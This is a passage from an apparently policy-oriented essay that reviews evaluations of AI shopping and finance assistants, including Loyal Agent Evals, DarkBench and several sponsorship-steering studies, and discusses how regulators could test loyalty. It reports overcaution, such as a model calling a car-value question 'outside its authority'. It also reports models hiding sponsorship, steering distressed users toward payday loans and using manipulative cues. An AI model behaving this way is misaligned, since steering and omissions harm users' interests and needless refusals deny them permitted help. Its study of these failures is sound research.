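*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test loyalty. It turns duties into a contract with specific commitments, such as disclosing commissions and asking before a purchase, then checks whether an agent's replies keep them. GPT-4o mini, an old model, passed the main check in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

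In all seven failures, the model was too cautious. In one, it was asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth and replied that the question was outside its authority. A firm that wrote strict duties into its assistant's instructions might get an assistant that complies with them because it does very little.

The framework is much less useful for assessing steering, since its check for conflicts of interest applied to only three scenarios. In another scenario, a good answer would have disclosed a 5% referral commission, but the scenario lacked the information the check needed. An earlier version of the software recorded a pass anyway, with the explanation "No compensation detected". Greenwood corrected this to "not applicable". The check can catch a missing disclosure, but no one can tell from a single reply whether a commission changed the recommendation. Adding a swap to each scenario would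 help considerably.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now old, with 660 prompts meant to bring out six "dark patterns". On average, AI judges found the patterns in 48% of replies, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common was "sneaking", or changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it, at 79%. Because the prompts were adversarial, these figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such replies. The brand bias category covers a developer favouring its own products, so it would miss a reply that favours a broker's fund. Kran and colleagues also note that they could not test companies' private system prompts, and that apps with push notifications might nag people in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

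The flight experiments come closer to the savings example because they count omissions. Wu and colleagues measured whether models hid unfavourable prices and disclosed sponsorship. When models recommended a sponsored flight to someone who had asked for another, they often left out the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89%. An evaluation that only searched replies for false statements would have missed these omissions.

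Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of these studies with human participants, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the financial part, people split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to the model or read the cards, and then split it again. The model changed more minds than the cards did. On public policy, the researchers also counted eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, though this is only a correlation.

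That result suggests that counting suspicious phrases may be a poor measure of a model's influence. It also suggests that a developer could remove the worst tactics from a model without making it much less influential. None of the eight cues covers leaving something out or putting an option first.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited real AI products by collecting 1,536 answers to shopping questions. Among answers that recommended products, ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79%, Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. An advice-only rule might therefore cover most of ChatGPT's shopping answers and few of Google's, even if both affected purchases. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so an auditor has to ask each question many times.

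These evaluations mostly examine text, except for the bookshop experiment, which tested order directly. None of them measures pre-filled amounts or message timing, which ordinary app code usually controls.

### Matching the tests to the triggers

If duties attach only to advice, a tester would show the assistant's replies to ordinary readers and ask whether the assistant had endorsed a particular option, with no need to measure the size of any effect. If duties attach to all influence, the tester would need a randomised comparison against an agreed baseline, and a regulator would have to decide how small an effect to ignore.

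If duties begin with a conflict of interest, the provider's financial records can establish the conflict, and a swap test shows whether it affected what the user was shown. If duties begin with trust or delegation, the relevant evidence includes the company's marketing, the permissions a user granted and what users thought the assistant was doing for them.

Establishing manipulation takes several tests. The noticing test helps show whether an influence was hidden, and design records help show whether anyone intended it. The EU's ban on manipulative AI also requires a distorted decision and significant harm, so an investigator would need a baseline and an outcomes test too. An investigator can usually check for a listed feature just by inspecting the product, without any of these tests.

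The results should also affect what a company has to do. If payment shifts users' choices and leaves them worse off by their own goals, the company should have to remove the slant. If payment shifts their choices but they do just as well, a lighter remedy such as disclosure may be enough, even though labels did little to reduce steering in the bookshop. If nobody pays but users still do worse, as in the variant, the company has to fix a problem of care rather than disloyalty.

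### Who should run the tests

Companies can run these tests most cheaply because they already have the users, logs and A/B testing software. They also have the strongest reason to choose a flattering baseline or stop testing once they get a good result. The SEC's abandoned proposal would have relied on firms to evaluate their own technology. Self-testing would be more credible if a firm had to register its baseline and measures in advance and keep every result for the regulator.

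To run a swap test, an independent auditor would need a copy of the real product, including its system prompt, ranking code and order form, and the ability to change which option pays the firm. For an outcomes test, the auditor would need records of what people bought, with names removed. An ordinary login would not provide this access. Firms can reasonably ask for confidentiality, since sellers could use published ranking code to game the rankings.

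Researchers without such access can still ask the same question hundreds of times from ordinary accounts and swap the names or prices in their prompts. They can find a slant this way, but they usually can't tell whether money caused it.

Developers and deployers should each test what they control. A developer can check whether its model tends to favour sponsors when asked to. Wu and colleagues found such large differences between models that a deployer can learn little about one model from a result for another. The broker still has to test the finished app, because the broker's own instructions and forms may introduce a slant the model didn't have.

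Results also go out of date. Figures from the original flight experiment imply that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time, but Maier and colleagues later measured 45%. They think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model while keeping its name. A yearly certificate could easily describe a model that nobody uses any more, so models should be retested after a major change to them or their instructions.

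### Stakes and vulnerability

Full experiments with human participants are too expensive to require for every list of novels an assistant recommends. Scrutiny should rise with how much people could lose, how hard the choice is to reverse and how many people use the product. A small shop might only need to keep a record of its system prompt and check a sample of replies. A broker with millions of customers could reasonably be required to run swap and outcomes tests before changing how its assistant presents funds.

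The case for extra scrutiny is strongest when people are already in trouble. When a user described financial distress to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These models are old or fairly small. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, but they estimate that it wrongly counted warnings as promotion less than 2% of the time.

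However, models don't always steer vulnerable people the most. In the flight experiment, they recommended the expensive sponsored option to apparently well-off users 64.1% of the time and to disadvantaged users 48.6% of the time. The lower rate could still do more harm, because a few hundred dollars matters much more to someone who is short of rent. A test that counted only steering would miss this difference and show the models treating poorer users better.

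Testing by group can reveal such differences. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from the UK and US often failed to predict those from India. But this testing requires data on income, age or health, which a company could also use to steer people more effectively. Having volunteers share these details with an independent auditor would be safer than profiling every customer. Where even that is impractical, a regulator can base the level of scrutiny on the product. An assistant that offers loans, or can invest someone's entire savings, deserves a stricter test than one that sells books, and the regulator can decide this without knowing which customers are in debt.
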